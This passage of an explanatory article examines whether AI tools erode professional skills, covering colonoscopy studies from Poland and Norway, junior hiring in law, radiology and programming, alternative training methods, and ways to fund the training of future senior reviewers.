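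Before the centres introduced the AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in 648 examinations done without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, patients examined without the software were worse off than if the centres had never bought it.

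The patients examined later were younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The rate was still lower in the later group after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Other differences could explain the fall, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed, but the estimate is too imprecise to be very reassuring.

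Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days when the software was off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the result a "signal" and points out that it doesn't show a lasting loss or establish the cause.

The Norwegian trial suggests the effect may be smaller than the Polish study found. Among its experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted Polish figure was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, and the studies counted different kinds of polyp, so the results may not conflict. But it would be unwise to treat the Polish figure as typical.

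Even a modest loss of skill would matter where software replaces one of two readers, because the remaining reader has to catch what the software misses.

### Where is the training work disappearing?

The premises about work and hiring hold in some professions but not in others. Generative tools can cut the hours spent on first-pass document review by at least three-quarters, yet large American law firms hired almost as many graduates in 2025 as in 2022. Radiology trainees still mostly read whole scans, and American hospitals offer more training places than they did in 2022. Programming fits the full argument most closely, since firms that adopted a coding assistant hired fewer juniors for the jobs with the most coding.

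iKang, which kept its more experienced radiologists, shows why an individual employer may not worry. The company can rely for years on people who learned to read scans before it bought the software. When they retire, it may be able to hire radiologists whom hospitals have trained. This works as long as enough other employers keep training people, which is the problem that Becker and Afrouzi's group describe.

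### Other ways to learn judgement

Real first-pass work is a slow way to learn about rare findings. In Norway's breast screening programme, a trainee who read 5,000 mammograms would see only about 32 cancers. A practice set in which one case in four was a cancer would provide as many in fewer than 130 cases, and the trainee could check each answer immediately. Artificial Lawyer's *Broken Ladder* (2026) similarly proposes simulated transactions in which junior lawyers can make mistakes without harming a client. But practice sets can teach the wrong expectations. A trainee used to finding cancer in one case in four may recall too many healthy women, so trainees would still need to read some ordinary cases.

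AI could also give trainees feedback on each real case, which seniors rarely have time to give. The timing of that feedback probably matters. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the AI's marks appeared while the doctor was still looking, so trainees did not have to search for the polyp themselves first. A tool that showed its answer only after the trainee had committed to one might teach more, but the trial did not test this.

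Another possibility is that juniors start on harder work sooner. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to law firms, expects first- and second-year lawyers to move into new roles such as AI compliance specialist, setting usage policies and assessing vendors' claims. Those skills are different from knowing whether a document is privileged, so a junior who manages an AI tool well may still be unable to tell when its answer is wrong.

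### Will employers need as many seniors?

The shortage in Gan's equation develops so slowly that modest gains in productivity could prevent it. In the example, the number of seniors falls by 1 per cent in the first year after the lag and more slowly after that. If the volume of work stayed the same, each senior would have to handle about 1 per cent more cases every year, and eventually 43 per cent more in total, because 700 seniors would be doing the work of 1,000. If volume grew by 2 per cent a year, the annual gain would have to be about 3 per cent.

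AI may well save seniors' time too, but most of the savings so far have been in first-pass work. In some open-source software projects, experienced developers had more to review after less experienced contributors got access to AI. If the same happened in professional review, the shortage of seniors would arrive sooner than the equation suggests, because demand for them would rise before the supply fell.

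By the time juniors not hired today would have become seniors, AI might make most final determinations itself. Models are improving at judgement quickly enough to make this a serious possibility in the 2030s. A profession that kept training at the old rate would then have paid to train reviewers it didn't need.

Training too few people is harder to correct than training too many. An employer that trains too many can reduce its intake the following year, but one that trains too few has to wait *L* years for new seniors or hire them from another employer. This is a good reason to keep training more people than current workloads seem to justify, especially where a missed error can kill a patient.

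### What employers and training bodies have changed

By late 2026 there were more proposals than changes. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had published a curriculum on using AI safely, according to Pedersen and colleagues. The Law Society of British Columbia has warned lawyers since 2023 that generative AI is no substitute for professional judgement, but that warning doesn't give juniors any practice. Tiffany Tucker of the University of Houston Law Center told Axios that law students who can use AI are becoming more attractive to employers.

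Artificial Lawyer also recommends that firms teach juniors to audit AI and find its weaknesses. A trial Sánchez describes suggests a short course won't be enough. In the trial, 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of AI training received a language model's suggestions on six written cases. Doctors whose suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not fully protect them from these errors, but because every doctor had taken it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

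Paying for training is harder than designing it. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants and loans, as well as contracts under which trainees would repay the firm by accepting lower pay for a period after they qualify. Garicano suggests that competing firms could share the cost. He also points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training. In the earlier example, if the junior's pay made up $90,000 of the $120,000 annual cost, the refund could be as much as $81,000, and the firm would gain $31,000 a year instead of losing $50,000.

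Sánchez proposes that hospitals consider testing doctors regularly without AI, much as American laboratories already test the people who examine cervical smears. If employers also tested trainees this way, they could find out within a few years whether those who learned with AI were falling behind, long before the number of seniors began to drop.
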